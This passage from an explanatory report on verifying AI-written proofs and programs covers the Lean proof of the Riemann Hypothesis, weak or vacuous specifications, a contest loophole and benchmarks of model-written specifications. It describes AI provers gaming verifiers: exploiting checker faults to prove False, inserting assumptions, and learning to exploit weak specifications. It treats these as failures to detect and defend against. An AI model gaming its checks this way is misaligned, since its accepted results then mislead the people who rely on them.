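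By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of `False` must assume something beyond that logic. Mathematicians usually assume a set theory with certain very large infinite sets, and few of them doubt this theory. The proof then rules out programming errors in the checker, but its conclusion is only as certain as the assumption.

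### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The largest test of these defences came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis produced with Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge published a four-page statement but no readable proof, because a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Confidence in the result therefore depended almost entirely on the checkers.

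The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathlib had contained a formal statement of it since before the proof existed, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it. In ordinary notation, the statement says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

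This gave the reviewers a trusted copy that neither Alpöge nor Claude had written for the occasion.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified the statement and the proof. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they had checked that the formal statement expresses the problem correctly, that the code compiles, that the theorem proved is the expected one, and that the proof is valid. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people independently built the library and obtained the same proof file, which makes it unlikely that one person's computer altered the result.

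Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the two groups as having "full confidence" in the proof. They had run several checkers on an inert export, so no code in Alpöge's source files could interfere. The checkers included Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and tools other developers had written in different languages.

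Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, carried out his own checks and published a log. News reports of the log give this picture for 22 November:

| Question | Sutherland's check | State |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compile? | compiled all 175,187 modules | no errors |
| Does it add assumptions? | listed the axioms behind the five main theorems | only Lean's three standard axioms |
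| Does it prove the right statements? | compared the five theorems with trusted versions | all matched |
| Do separate checkers accept the whole export? | ran nanoda and con-leche | both accepted it, in 27 minutes 42 seconds and 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Does another kernel accept each module? | ran lean4lean | accepted all of them |
| Does Lean's own kernel accept the whole export? | started a run | still running |
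| Does the entire process work from beginning to end? | started a run | still running |

Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised the limit. He also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This helps check the definitions, because a faulty version would probably not yield all of the hypothesis's usual consequences.

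The reports differ on whether Lean's own kernel had finished checking the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) says that every module had passed a replay through the kernel, whereas *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) says that the kernel was still checking the full export. Both may be right, since replaying the modules one by one is a separate run from checking the entire proof as a single export. The joint statement lists the official kernel among the checkers that the communities had used, so Sutherland's unfinished run was an additional check.

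The five theorems include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function. They do not cover the wider classes of functions to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but the Collatz case shows that simultaneous failure need not be a coincidence. A single bad step among 17 million lines would be enough if every checker mishandled it. The evidence against such a failure is still much stronger than it was for Kumar's file, which passed the official kernel and an outdated nanoda. Both had faults that their developers quickly fixed. Alpöge's proof passed the repaired kernel and several other checkers, two of which have proofs of their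 own correctness. An inconsistency in Lean's logic or an error in Mathlib's statement would affect them all.

Human mathematicians may eventually provide evidence for the hypothesis that does not depend on Lean. Alpöge intends to study and simplify his argument, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of its methods. Mathematicians are also examining a separate proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a draft of about 900 pages written without AI, which would independently establish the hypothesis if it holds up.

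The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as "Unsolved" on 22 November. Its rules normally require publication in a recognised journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* later reported that the institute had moved the hypothesis from "Unsolved" to "Active problems". The headline presents this as recognition of the solution, but the text describes it as the start of a review. The summary also names the wrong mathematician as the prover, so its other details may be unreliable. In either case, the institute had not awarded the prize or declared the two-year condition met.

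### A model that searches against the checker

The rate of false accepts is probably very close to zero for an ordinary prover. Both of the July faults required programs that bypassed Lean's front end, and proving a theorem with tactics does not require writing such a program. A repair tool can produce a wrong patch that passes a test suite by accident on its first attempt, but no known kernel fault is that easy to trigger.

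False proofs are a greater risk if the search can reach a fault in the verifier and benefits from using it. If working exploits are as common among the candidates as correct proofs, about half of the accepted proofs will be false. A model trained on these verdicts could learn the exploit and, because any theorem follows from a proof of `False`, reuse it for every theorem instead of finding correct proofs.

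An accepted false proof is easier to detect than test overfitting. If a system sometimes tries to prove a statement and sometimes its negation, as AlphaProof did, the fault is exposed when the checker accepts proofs of both. The system can also include statements known to be false and stop if the checker accepts a proof of one. Users can recheck exported proofs after each repair to the kernel. Rechecking shows which old proofs fail, but it does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

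Lean gives the most reliable verdict available to any of the searches described so far, provided that the build is isolated, the statement is fixed, the list of axioms is short and several current checkers are used. The verdict is "exact" in the sense that false acceptances do not accumulate as a model samples more proofs without looking for faults in the system. A capable model that does look for faults may still find one before the developers do. Dafny, Verus and Nagini offer less protection because they do not normally produce a complete proof that an independent checker could examine, so a search that uses them depends on both the translator and the solver being correct.

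## What if the specification or theorem statement is wrong?

A proof checker compares a program with its specification. It cannot tell what the author of the specification wanted, so if the two differ, a correct proof can certify a useless program. Find needs only a small change to show this. Without the third postcondition, which rules out earlier positions of x, Dafny should accept the following:

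```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length            // range
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x    // match
{
  i := a.Length;
}
```

The length is within the permitted range, and the match clause applies only to results below the length. The method therefore meets its specification on every array, although it reports every element as absent. It has no loop and needs no annotations, so it would be easier for a model to verify than the real Find. Even the weak test suite from earlier would catch it, because a search for 7 in [4, 7, 9] should return 1 and this method returns 3.

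The next version has all three postconditions, but also a precondition that no array can satisfy:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires a.Length < 0
  // followed by the range, match and first clauses of the original Find
{
  i := -5;
}
```

Dafny has to prove the postconditions only for calls that satisfy the precondition. No call can satisfy this one, so any body that compiles will verify. If Dafny also checks the code that calls this method, it will reject that code because the caller cannot establish the precondition. It gives no such warning about calls from unverified code.

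### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example in Find | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | the precondition requires a negative length | every program verifies |
| Too weak | the "first" clause is missing | correct programs verify, and so do some wrong ones |
| Too strong | the result must be below the length even when x is absent | no program verifies |
| Wrong definition | the "first" clause uses a predicate `IsFirst`, whose definition skips position 0 | the clause looks right, but a program that ignores position 0 can verify |
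| Wrong informal statement | the author wanted the first position but asked for "a position of x" | the translation is faithful, and a program that returns the last position verifies |

Some cases described earlier fit this table. The cowbell task's specification was too weak because its postcondition required only a result of at least 0. The specification that no program could satisfy, which led a model to insert an assumption, was too strong.

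People tend to notice when an error makes a specification too strong, because the search fails and somebody asks why. But if the error makes it too weak, the search ends in an accepted proof, so nobody has a reason to recheck the specification.

Wrong definitions are a particular risk in mathematics, because many open problems use concepts that Mathlib lacks. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, gave an example in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread started by Nguyễn (2025). The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture claims that two invariants of an elliptic curve are equal. Mathlib had elliptic curves at the time but neither invariant, so anyone stating the conjecture in Lean would first have had to define both. Joseph Myers reports in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread started by Rute (2025), that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean,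 contained over 4,000 lines of supporting material intended for Mathlib in December 2025. He adds that some of these definitions may need more lemmas to show that they are correct and usable.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, on problem 124 from Thomas Bloom's online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, but of an easier problem than the one in the original paper.

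The problem is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct powers of a few given whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The sum of 1/(d − 1) over the bases d must be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

In the easier version, each base also contributes its zeroth power, which is 1. The powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order are then

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

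By Brown's criterion, if such a list begins with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive integer is a sum of entries. For example, 16 meets this condition because the earlier entries add up to 26.

In general, let N be any entry after the first. For each base d, let D be the smallest power of d that does not come before N in the list, so D is at least N. The powers of d that do come before N add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these up over all the bases gives at least (N − 1) times the sum of 1/(d − 1), which is at least N − 1 because that sum is at least 1. Every entry therefore satisfies Brown's criterion.

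The harder version leaves out the 1s. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins with 3, so Brown's criterion no longer applies. The bases must also have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Bloom wrote in Nguyễn's thread that Aristotle's proof appears to have no bearing on this version, which Erdős and three co-authors posed in 1996. The easier version comes from two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Terence Tao's explanation, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, is that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis.

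The error, if there was one, arose before anyone used Lean. Buzzard at first suspected a problem with DeepMind's formal statement, but Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had proved a question that Erdős did ask in at least one source. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind in 1997 and wrote it down wrongly. He also noted weak evidence that Erdős meant exactly what he wrote, since the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument and its authors may have overlooked it.

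The proof is valid under either reading, but its importance depends on which question people cared about. Bloom compared the easier version to a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it in the intervening years. By contrast, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes number 728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together solved it some weeks after number 124 was solved.

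Collections like this probably contain more such cases. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Myers notes that the literal statement of an open problem can be much easier to prove or disprove than the intended one.

A prover that works through a whole collection will solve these easy statements first. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 open problems are easy only because they were misstated, and that a prover solves 40 of those but only 19 of the other 950. Then 40 of its 59 proofs, about two thirds, are for misstated problems, although only one problem in 20 was misstated.

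### Faulty statements in benchmarks

Benchmarks for provers contain similar mistakes, such as the false statements in miniF2F and Verina and the weak or mistranslated specifications that Bursuc and colleagues found in their own collection. A false statement is certain to show up as a failure, which lowers every prover's score, but a statement that is easier than the original raises scores and may go unnoticed. If Lean's logic is consistent and its kernel made no mistake, the perfect scores on PutnamBench mean that none of the 672 statements in that version is false, though some could still be easier than the competition problems they formalize.

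### A contest with a reported loophole

In July 2026 the security company zkSecurity opened zk.golf, a contest to write the smallest correct circuit for a given task. The circuits are for zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. A circuit here is a list of equations relating the inputs, the output and some intermediate values. Contestants could submit any circuit with a Lean proof that it met the organisers' interface, which consists of assumptions about the inputs (the precondition) and a specification (the postcondition). The organisers checked the proofs with comparator and ranked the circuits by the total number of equations and allocated variables.

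Each submission had to prove two theorems:

- Soundness: if the assumptions hold and some values satisfy the equations, the output meets the specification.
- Completeness: if the assumptions hold, an honest party can find values that satisfy the equations.

zkSecurity's launch post, *zk.golf*, explains why soundness alone would be too weak. The smallest sound circuit would probably contain one equation, 1 = 0. No values satisfy it, so nobody could use the circuit to prove any claim, true or false. Completeness excludes this circuit because an honest party could not satisfy it. According to the post, the soundness and completeness theorems together determine exactly the right circuit.

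However, both theorems take the assumptions as premises. If the assumptions can never hold, both theorems are true of every circuit, including 1 = 0, just as every program satisfies the Find specification when the length is negative. *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, a one-paragraph post, reports a similar case in which an entrant called QED Audit took over the leaderboard by making a premise always false.

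The report is unconfirmed, because it is second-hand and its author admits to being unsure of the mechanism. It is also unclear how this could have happened, since the organisers wrote the assumptions and comparator is supposed to ensure that a submission proves the required theorem. If the report is right, some premise must have depended on the circuit the contestant supplied. Some circuits need no premise about their inputs. In zkSecurity's *Verifying Poseidon in Clean*, which describes a proof about a hash function, the assumption is `True`, so it can't make the theorem vacuously true.

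Ranking accepted programs by length or speed makes a weak specification more dangerous, because a program that does nothing is usually shorter and faster than one that does the task. A search that stops at the first accepted program returns a useless one only if it happens to find it first, whereas a search for the shortest or fastest program favors useless ones. If a contest ranked verified versions of Find by length, the one-line method that always returns `a.Length` would win.

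### When a model writes the specification

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, examined what happens to the intended behaviour when a model prepares code for a verifier. VeriFast is an automatic verifier for C and other languages, particularly suited to programs that use pointers. They took 303 C functions and described each one's intended behaviour in three ways: in ordinary language, as formal preconditions and postconditions, and as formal conditions with extra details that VeriFast needs, such as limits on integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all much older than today's models, then had to produce a version that VeriFast would accept.

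People compared the preconditions and postconditions in each of the 2,727 outputs with the behaviour that the input had described:

| Input | Equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Otherwise changed | Accepted by VeriFast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 | 24.6% |
| Formal conditions | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 | 29.5% |
| Formal conditions with extra details | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 | 39.9% |

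The model weakened the specification in 114 of the 909 outputs (12.5 per cent) where it had to translate from ordinary language, but in only 2 of the 1,818 that began with formal conditions. Fan and colleagues report these changes separately from the verification results, so it is unclear how many of the weakened specifications VeriFast accepted.

"Equivalent" means only that the output matched the input, which may have been weak. The paper's main example is `append_tail`, a C function that should add a value to the end of a linked list. Its precondition requires a list without cycles, and its postcondition requires the returned list to have no cycles either. Neither mentions the value, so a function that returned the original list unchanged would satisfy both. The conditions are reasonable for proving that the function handles memory safely and returns a well-formed list, but they do not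 establish that it appends anything.

The researchers also repaired 354 rejected outputs by hand and classified the 1,652 errors they found:

| Type | Meaning | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile | VeriFast cannot parse the text or its types do not match | the conditions stand before the function's signature instead of after it | 383 |
| Practical | the logic is sound, but VeriFast needs more help to complete the proof | a missing command to unfold a definition | 1,167 |
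| Theoretical | the logic is wrong or insufficient | a loop invariant records that an array has ten elements, but not that they are zero | 102 |

These figures cover why VeriFast rejected outputs, not how often it accepted a wrong specification. "Specification" in this study also includes loop invariants and other proof annotations, which account for most of the errors. Only 22 of the theoretical errors concern preconditions, postconditions or the definitions they use. Counting rejections would usually miss a postcondition that is merely too weak, because it may not cause one. The sample came from functions that were difficult for the models, so the error counts do not describe the whole collection.

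### Is this test overfitting in a new place?

Amrollahi and colleagues explain test overfitting with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A weak specification can become a target in the same way.

Let T be the set of programs that pass the tests, S the set that meet the specification, and I the set that do what the author intended. If the tests follow from the specification, S lies inside T. Test overfitting means choosing a program that is in T but outside S. A sound verifier prevents this. If the specification is too weak, some programs are in S but outside I, and the verifier accepts them. In the earlier formula for the reliability of an accepted program, the share q of wrong candidates that the oracle accepts is zero only if "wrong" means "outside S".

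More sampling does not help when the specification is wrong, since every run can end in the same useless program. For the same reason, agreement between runs is not evidence that the program is right.

A test suite is a list of examples that usually omits too many inputs to list, whereas a specification is a general statement, so a reader can notice that Find's postconditions never rule out a false report that x is absent. Restoring the third clause closes that gap for every array, while another test would cover only one more array. People can also argue about a specification before any program exists. Within hours of the first post in Nguyễn's thread on Number 124, Bloom could explain which version Aristotle had proved, because the competing statements were there to compare.

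But reading a specification correctly takes effort and expertise. In the study by Fan and colleagues, at least two people judged whether each output's conditions still had the same meaning. Even though most of the functions were short, the judges disagreed more than 275 times on the 909 outputs that started from ordinary language before settling on a verdict. Their overall Cohen's kappa was 0.38, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Timothy Chow, in Rute's thread, thinks it is very hard for an average referee to make sure that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even when the author is cooperative.

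A specification is therefore easier to inspect than the omissions of a test suite, but this helps only if somebody competent inspects it. zkSecurity's launch post argues that people should review specifications instead of circuits, because a specification can be written in the most natural way, without concern for speed. This is a good argument for reviewing less text, but the reported loophole suggests that reviewers have to check every premise of the theorem, not just the clause that describes the output.

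### Do stronger searchers find more gaps?

Tan's first experiment with Dafny showed that training can teach a model to exploit weak specifications. It is less clear whether a stronger model exploits more specification gaps than a weaker one under the same conditions.

The few reports from practice are only suggestive. In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI systems had rarely used quirks of Lean to make a proof look better than it was. He mentioned the simple trick of placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem, which makes it vacuous. Alexeev replied that misformalisation was the biggest problem when nobody was trying to cheat. The report about zk.golf came about seven months later, but there are too few incidents to tell whether the cause is better models or more frequent attempts.

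AI systems can find similar gaps in ordinary software. QED Audit, the entrant named in the zk.golf report, develops a system that searches for bugs and writes programs to exploit them. *QED x Commonware* (O'Grady, 2026) describes several bugs the system found. In one, a program verified only the sum of two digital signatures, although later steps relied on each signature separately. An attacker could subtract an amount from one and add it to the other without changing the sum. The article concludes that all the bugs it describes arose because the software checked a weaker property than other components assumed. A weak specification has the same flaw, although these checks were ordinary code and not formal statements. It is unknown whether QED Audit's system found the loophole in the contest.

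In the VeriFast experiment, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of accepted outputs (39.7 per cent) and the fewest weakened specifications (17 of 909), while GPT-4o had the lowest share (24.5 per cent) and the most weakened specifications (56). However, the experiment did not reward the models for successful proofs, so it measured how faithfully they translated under little pressure to cheat.

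A stronger searcher is also better at the intended task, so the number of exploited gaps can rise while their share falls. In the example with 1,000 open problems, suppose an improved prover solves all 50 of the accidentally easy ones and half of the other 950. It finds ten more unintended solutions than before, but unintended solutions make up only 50 of its 525 proofs, or under 10 per cent. The outcome would be different in a contest that rewards the program that uses the fewest resources, because a searcher able to do the intended task would still score better by exploiting the gap.

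## How can a specification be checked?

No prover can decide whether a specification matches an intention, because provers compare formal statements and an intention is not one. Writing the intention in a formal language would only produce another specification, open to the same doubt. People therefore have to rely on partial checks, each of which catches some faults and misses others.

### Results known to be right or wrong

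The most direct check is to test the specification itself. A tester picks some inputs, works out which results would be right or wrong, and evaluates the specification on each case. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use four kinds of case:

| Case | The specification should | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accept it | a program that fails on this input can verify |
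| Invalid input | reject it | a correct program may fail to verify, because its proof lacks a necessary assumption |
| Correct result | accept it | a program that returns this result cannot verify |
| Wrong result | reject it | a program that returns this result can verify |

An overly strict precondition is thus as dangerous as a lax postcondition, since both let wrong programs verify.

Find has no precondition, so only its results need testing. Here is what happens if its author forgets the third postcondition, which rules out earlier positions of x:

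| Search | Result | Correct? | Full specification | Without the third clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in [4, 7, 9] | 1 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 5 in [4, 7, 9] | 3 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 7 in [4, 7, 9] | 0 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 7 in [4, 7, 9] | 3 | no | rejects | accepts |
| 7 in [7, 4, 7] | 2 | no | rejects | accepts |

Either of the last two rows exposes the fault. Correct results never could, because removing a clause only makes a specification accept more.

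Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how many faults such cases catch. They started from specifications of Rust programs that they had proved equivalent to a reference, and made one clause stricter or laxer. They kept 943 altered specifications that the original program still satisfied, so that verification alone would not have revealed the change. Then they ran their test cases, about 15 per task:

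| Change | Caught |
|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 391 of 394 |
| Laxer precondition | 46 of 62 |
| Laxer postcondition | 334 of 415 |
| Stricter postcondition | 0 of 72 |

The zero arises because all the correct results came from running one reference program. If a task allows any position of x but the reference program returns the first, every correct result in the suite is the first position. A specification that demands the first position then passes, although it would reject other correct programs. Leaving out Find's third clause makes the postcondition weaker, and these suites missed about one in five faults of that kind.

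### Deliberately wrong programs

Mutation testing starts from a correct program and makes small changes to it. If a changed program, or mutant, still meets the specification, the specification may be too weak. These are four mutants of Find's loop:

| Change | Effect | Full specification | Without the third clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| start at position 1 | skips position 0, and returns 1 for an empty array | rejects | rejects |
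| stop at the first element that differs from x | returns a position without x | rejects | rejects |
| delete the test `a[i] != x` | always returns the length | rejects | accepts |
| write `i != a.Length` for `i < a.Length` | none | accepts | accepts |

The mutant that always returns the length survives only under the weakened specification, which reveals the missing clause. The mutant that starts at position 1 also misses an earlier x, but the weakened specification rejects it because it fails on the empty array. Whether mutation finds a fault therefore depends on which mutants the tester tries. Someone also has to examine the survivors, since a mutant that behaves exactly like the original should pass.

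Dafny can mislead a tester by rejecting a mutant that meets the specification. For example, the mutant of Find that always returns the length meets the weakened specification, but Dafny would report an error because the loop invariant "no x so far" is false for that mutant. The tester can remove the invariant, or run the mutants and evaluate the specification on their results.

The code before each bug fix in a project's history can serve as a mutant containing a real mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues used six such bugs from SWE-bench, two each from SymPy, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and Astropy (an astronomy library). In every case the project's tests had accepted the faulty code. For each bug, they modelled the code in Lean, wrote a specification based on the GitHub issue, and proved that the fixed version meets the specification and the faulty one does not.

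One of the SymPy bugs concerned derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. Given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] itself, because that list differs from the sorted list [0, 1] at both positions. The specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position, so this input shows that the code violates the specification.

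The six specifications have a median length of 28 lines, and Amrollahi and colleagues chose them from about twenty attempts. Some of the others captured the bug only under assumptions that did not carry over to the rest of the project. The chosen six are deliberately partial, and each states only the property that the bug violated. The fuller SWE-bench specifications by Ma and colleagues have a median length of 117 lines.

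These cases show that a short specification can express what a test suite missed. They are weaker evidence that an author would have thought of the property beforehand, because the researchers already knew about each bug.

### How well do models write specifications?

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how well models turn an informal description into a specification. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and had models write specifications for Verus:

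1. The model receives the problem, fixed data types for the input and output, and three sample cases, none of which shows an invalid input or a wrong result.
2. It writes a precondition and a postcondition. It can check them against the samples and revise them, within limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes.
3. The evaluator applies hidden cases of all four kinds, on average 234 per problem. It first asks Verus to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If Verus cannot do either, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it.
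4. The specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every case.

Many of the hidden cases come from "hacks". After a program has passed the official tests on Codeforces, another contestant can submit an input designed to break it. If the program returns a wrong result, the input and result together become a case that the specification must reject. Hacks therefore serve the same purpose as mutants, but they use real mistakes that people made.

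| Model | Passed the valid inputs and correct results | Passed all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Among the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should have, about a quarter also accepted something they should have rejected. Newer versions of these models exist and would probably do better. The three weakest models often wrote specifications that did not compile, so their scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus.

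Harder problems lowered every model's score, but even on the easiest group Gemini failed one time in ten. Some of the errors look minor. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, so its specification accepted 3 and 6. Another problem asks for the four sticks that make the best rectangle by a certain formula. The same model defined a function to compare rectangles but never used it, so the specification accepted any rectangle. On a problem about counting points inside circles, Gemini wrote such an elaborate calculation that its specification rejected correct answers, while Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler description.

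The models could often solve the problems they failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write Python programs for 187 problems that it had specified wrongly, and 153 of the programs (82 per cent) passed the tests. Its specifications also varied from run to run. In three runs over the whole benchmark, it specified 75.6 per cent of the problems correctly at least once but only 34.8 per cent correctly every time.

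*CodeSpecBench* (2026) had 15 models write preconditions and postconditions as executable Python, both for single functions and for code in whole repositories. The models were again much worse at writing specifications than programs. They also did substantially worse on repositories, which *Verus-SpecGym* does not cover, than on single functions.

### Comparison with a reference specification

If a trusted specification already exists, a proof of equivalence can show that a new one agrees with it on every input. *CLEVER* (2025) is a Lean benchmark built around such proofs. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, the benchmark has 161 problems with four tasks each. The model writes a specification, proves it equivalent to the benchmark's specification, writes a program, and proves that the program meets the benchmark's specification.

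A reference specification must not reveal the program. One of CLEVER's problems is to add x and y, and its reference specification describes the sum using subtraction, so the answer x + y does not appear in it.

Proving two specifications equivalent means proving that each implies the other, and the direction that fails indicates the kind of fault. Find's full postcondition implies the version without the third clause. The reverse implication is false, so the weakened version is too lax. For example, it allows a search for 7 in [7] to return 1, which the full postcondition forbids.

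According to the audit, later systems have reported results for only parts of CLEVER's sequence of tasks. In a broader measurement for Verus, Wang and colleagues gave models existing programs and collected 7,081 specifications that the models wrote for them. For each one, Verus had accepted a proof that the program meets the specification. Wang and colleagues could prove only 46.8 per cent of these specifications equivalent to the reference. Even among those that passed every available test case, the share was 63.2 per cent.

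Some of the remaining specifications are probably right, because failing to prove that a specification is equivalent to the reference does not show that the two differ. Of the specifications that at least one check flagged, more than half were flagged only because a proof failed. Even when the two do differ, the error may be in the reference. In one task, 11 specifications failed the comparison. After the researchers restored a guarantee missing from the reference, 10 of the 11 became provably equivalent to it.

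### Translation back into plain language

Most people who commission a program cannot read Dafny or Lean, but they can read a plain-language version of a specification. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automated much of this comparison, using rules from Texas law:

1. A model translates a rule into a logical formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into plain language without seeing the original rule.
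3. It translates this new text into a second formula.
4. An SMT solver determines whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If the formulas differ, at least one translation has changed the meaning. A model then identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it, for up to three rounds. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the formulas initially agreed for 45 to 67 per cent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repair, they agreed for 79 to 86 per cent.

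To find out whether agreement meant anything, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalisations without knowing the solver's verdict:

| Solver's verdict | Faithful | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 13 | 1 |
| Not equivalent | 8 | 3 |

In this small sample, agreement was a good sign that the original formalisation was faithful. Disagreement was weak evidence of a mistake in it, because the original was faithful in 8 of the 11 cases of disagreement. The error may arise in a later translation, which does not affect the first formula.

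The method cannot detect an omission that survives the round trip. Suppose the first translation of Find's description leaves out the word "first". A faithful back-translation then reads "return a position of x, or the length of the array", and translating that produces the same weak specification, so the solver finds the two equivalent. A person who compared the new sentence with the original request could still notice the missing word. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett do not claim that their results carry over to code.

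### Expected consequences

An author can also write down facts that ought to follow from the specification and try to prove them. Find should have exactly one correct result for each array and x. In Dafny, where `|a|` is the length of a sequence, the author could state that as a lemma:

```
predicate Spec(a: seq<int>, x: int, i: int)
{
  0 <= i <= |a|
  && (i < |a| ==> a[i] == x)
  && (forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x)
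}

lemma Unique(a: seq<int>, x: int, i: int, j: int)
  requires Spec(a, x, i) && Spec(a, x, j)
  ensures i == j
{ }
```

The lemma holds because two different results would contradict each other. If i were smaller than j, the match clause for i would make a[i] equal to x, while the last clause for j would make a[i] different from x. Without that last clause, the lemma is false because a search for 7 in [7] could return 0 or 1. Sutherland used the same idea to check the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis when he derived known equivalents from it.

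A wrong specification can still have the expected consequences. For example, one that requires Find to always return the length of the array also has exactly one correct result, so it would pass this check.

At a minimum, a specification should not be vacuous. Wang and colleagues tested for this by using Verus to try to prove that each precondition was always false or each postcondition always true. This check needs no reference, and a successful proof establishes a definite defect. It found only 104 defective specifications among the 7,081, whereas 1,672 failed a test case. The rate varied greatly between systems. With GPT-4o, 12.6 per cent of the specifications from a workflow based on the AutoVerus tool had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4 per cent from the StarVerus workflow. The AutoVerus workflow nevertheless passed verification on more tasks (77.0 against 73.4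 per cent), so ranking the two by verification alone would favour the one that produced more vacuous specifications.

### Human and machine readers

A reader can look for faults that no one has written a test or lemma for. Amrollahi and colleagues say reviewers should check for vacuous conditions, postconditions that are too weak, and differences in behavior between the Lean model and the original code. They argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite, because reviewers may disagree about whether the specification is right but not about what it literally requires. The judges' disagreements in the VeriFast study suggest that the literal meaning can still be hard to see.

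Review is more practical when another check first narrows down which specifications to read. Wang and colleagues screened 762 reference specifications and selected 61 for review. The reviewers considered 36 of these probably defective. The other 701 may contain defects that the screening missed.

Language models can read far more specifications than people can, but they miss many faults. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications it had written. It approved 49 (26 per cent) of the 191 that failed a hidden case, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every hidden case.

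### Keeping the specification fixed

Checking a specification is pointless if the search can then change it. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) guards against this when models repair Isabelle proofs. The developer marks the part of the file that the model may edit. CAPRI compares everything else, including definitions and theorem statements, with the original byte by byte, and searches for commands such as `sorry`. It accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and the protected text is unchanged. It therefore rejects even harmless reformatting outside the marked region, which the audit by Ma and colleagues allows.

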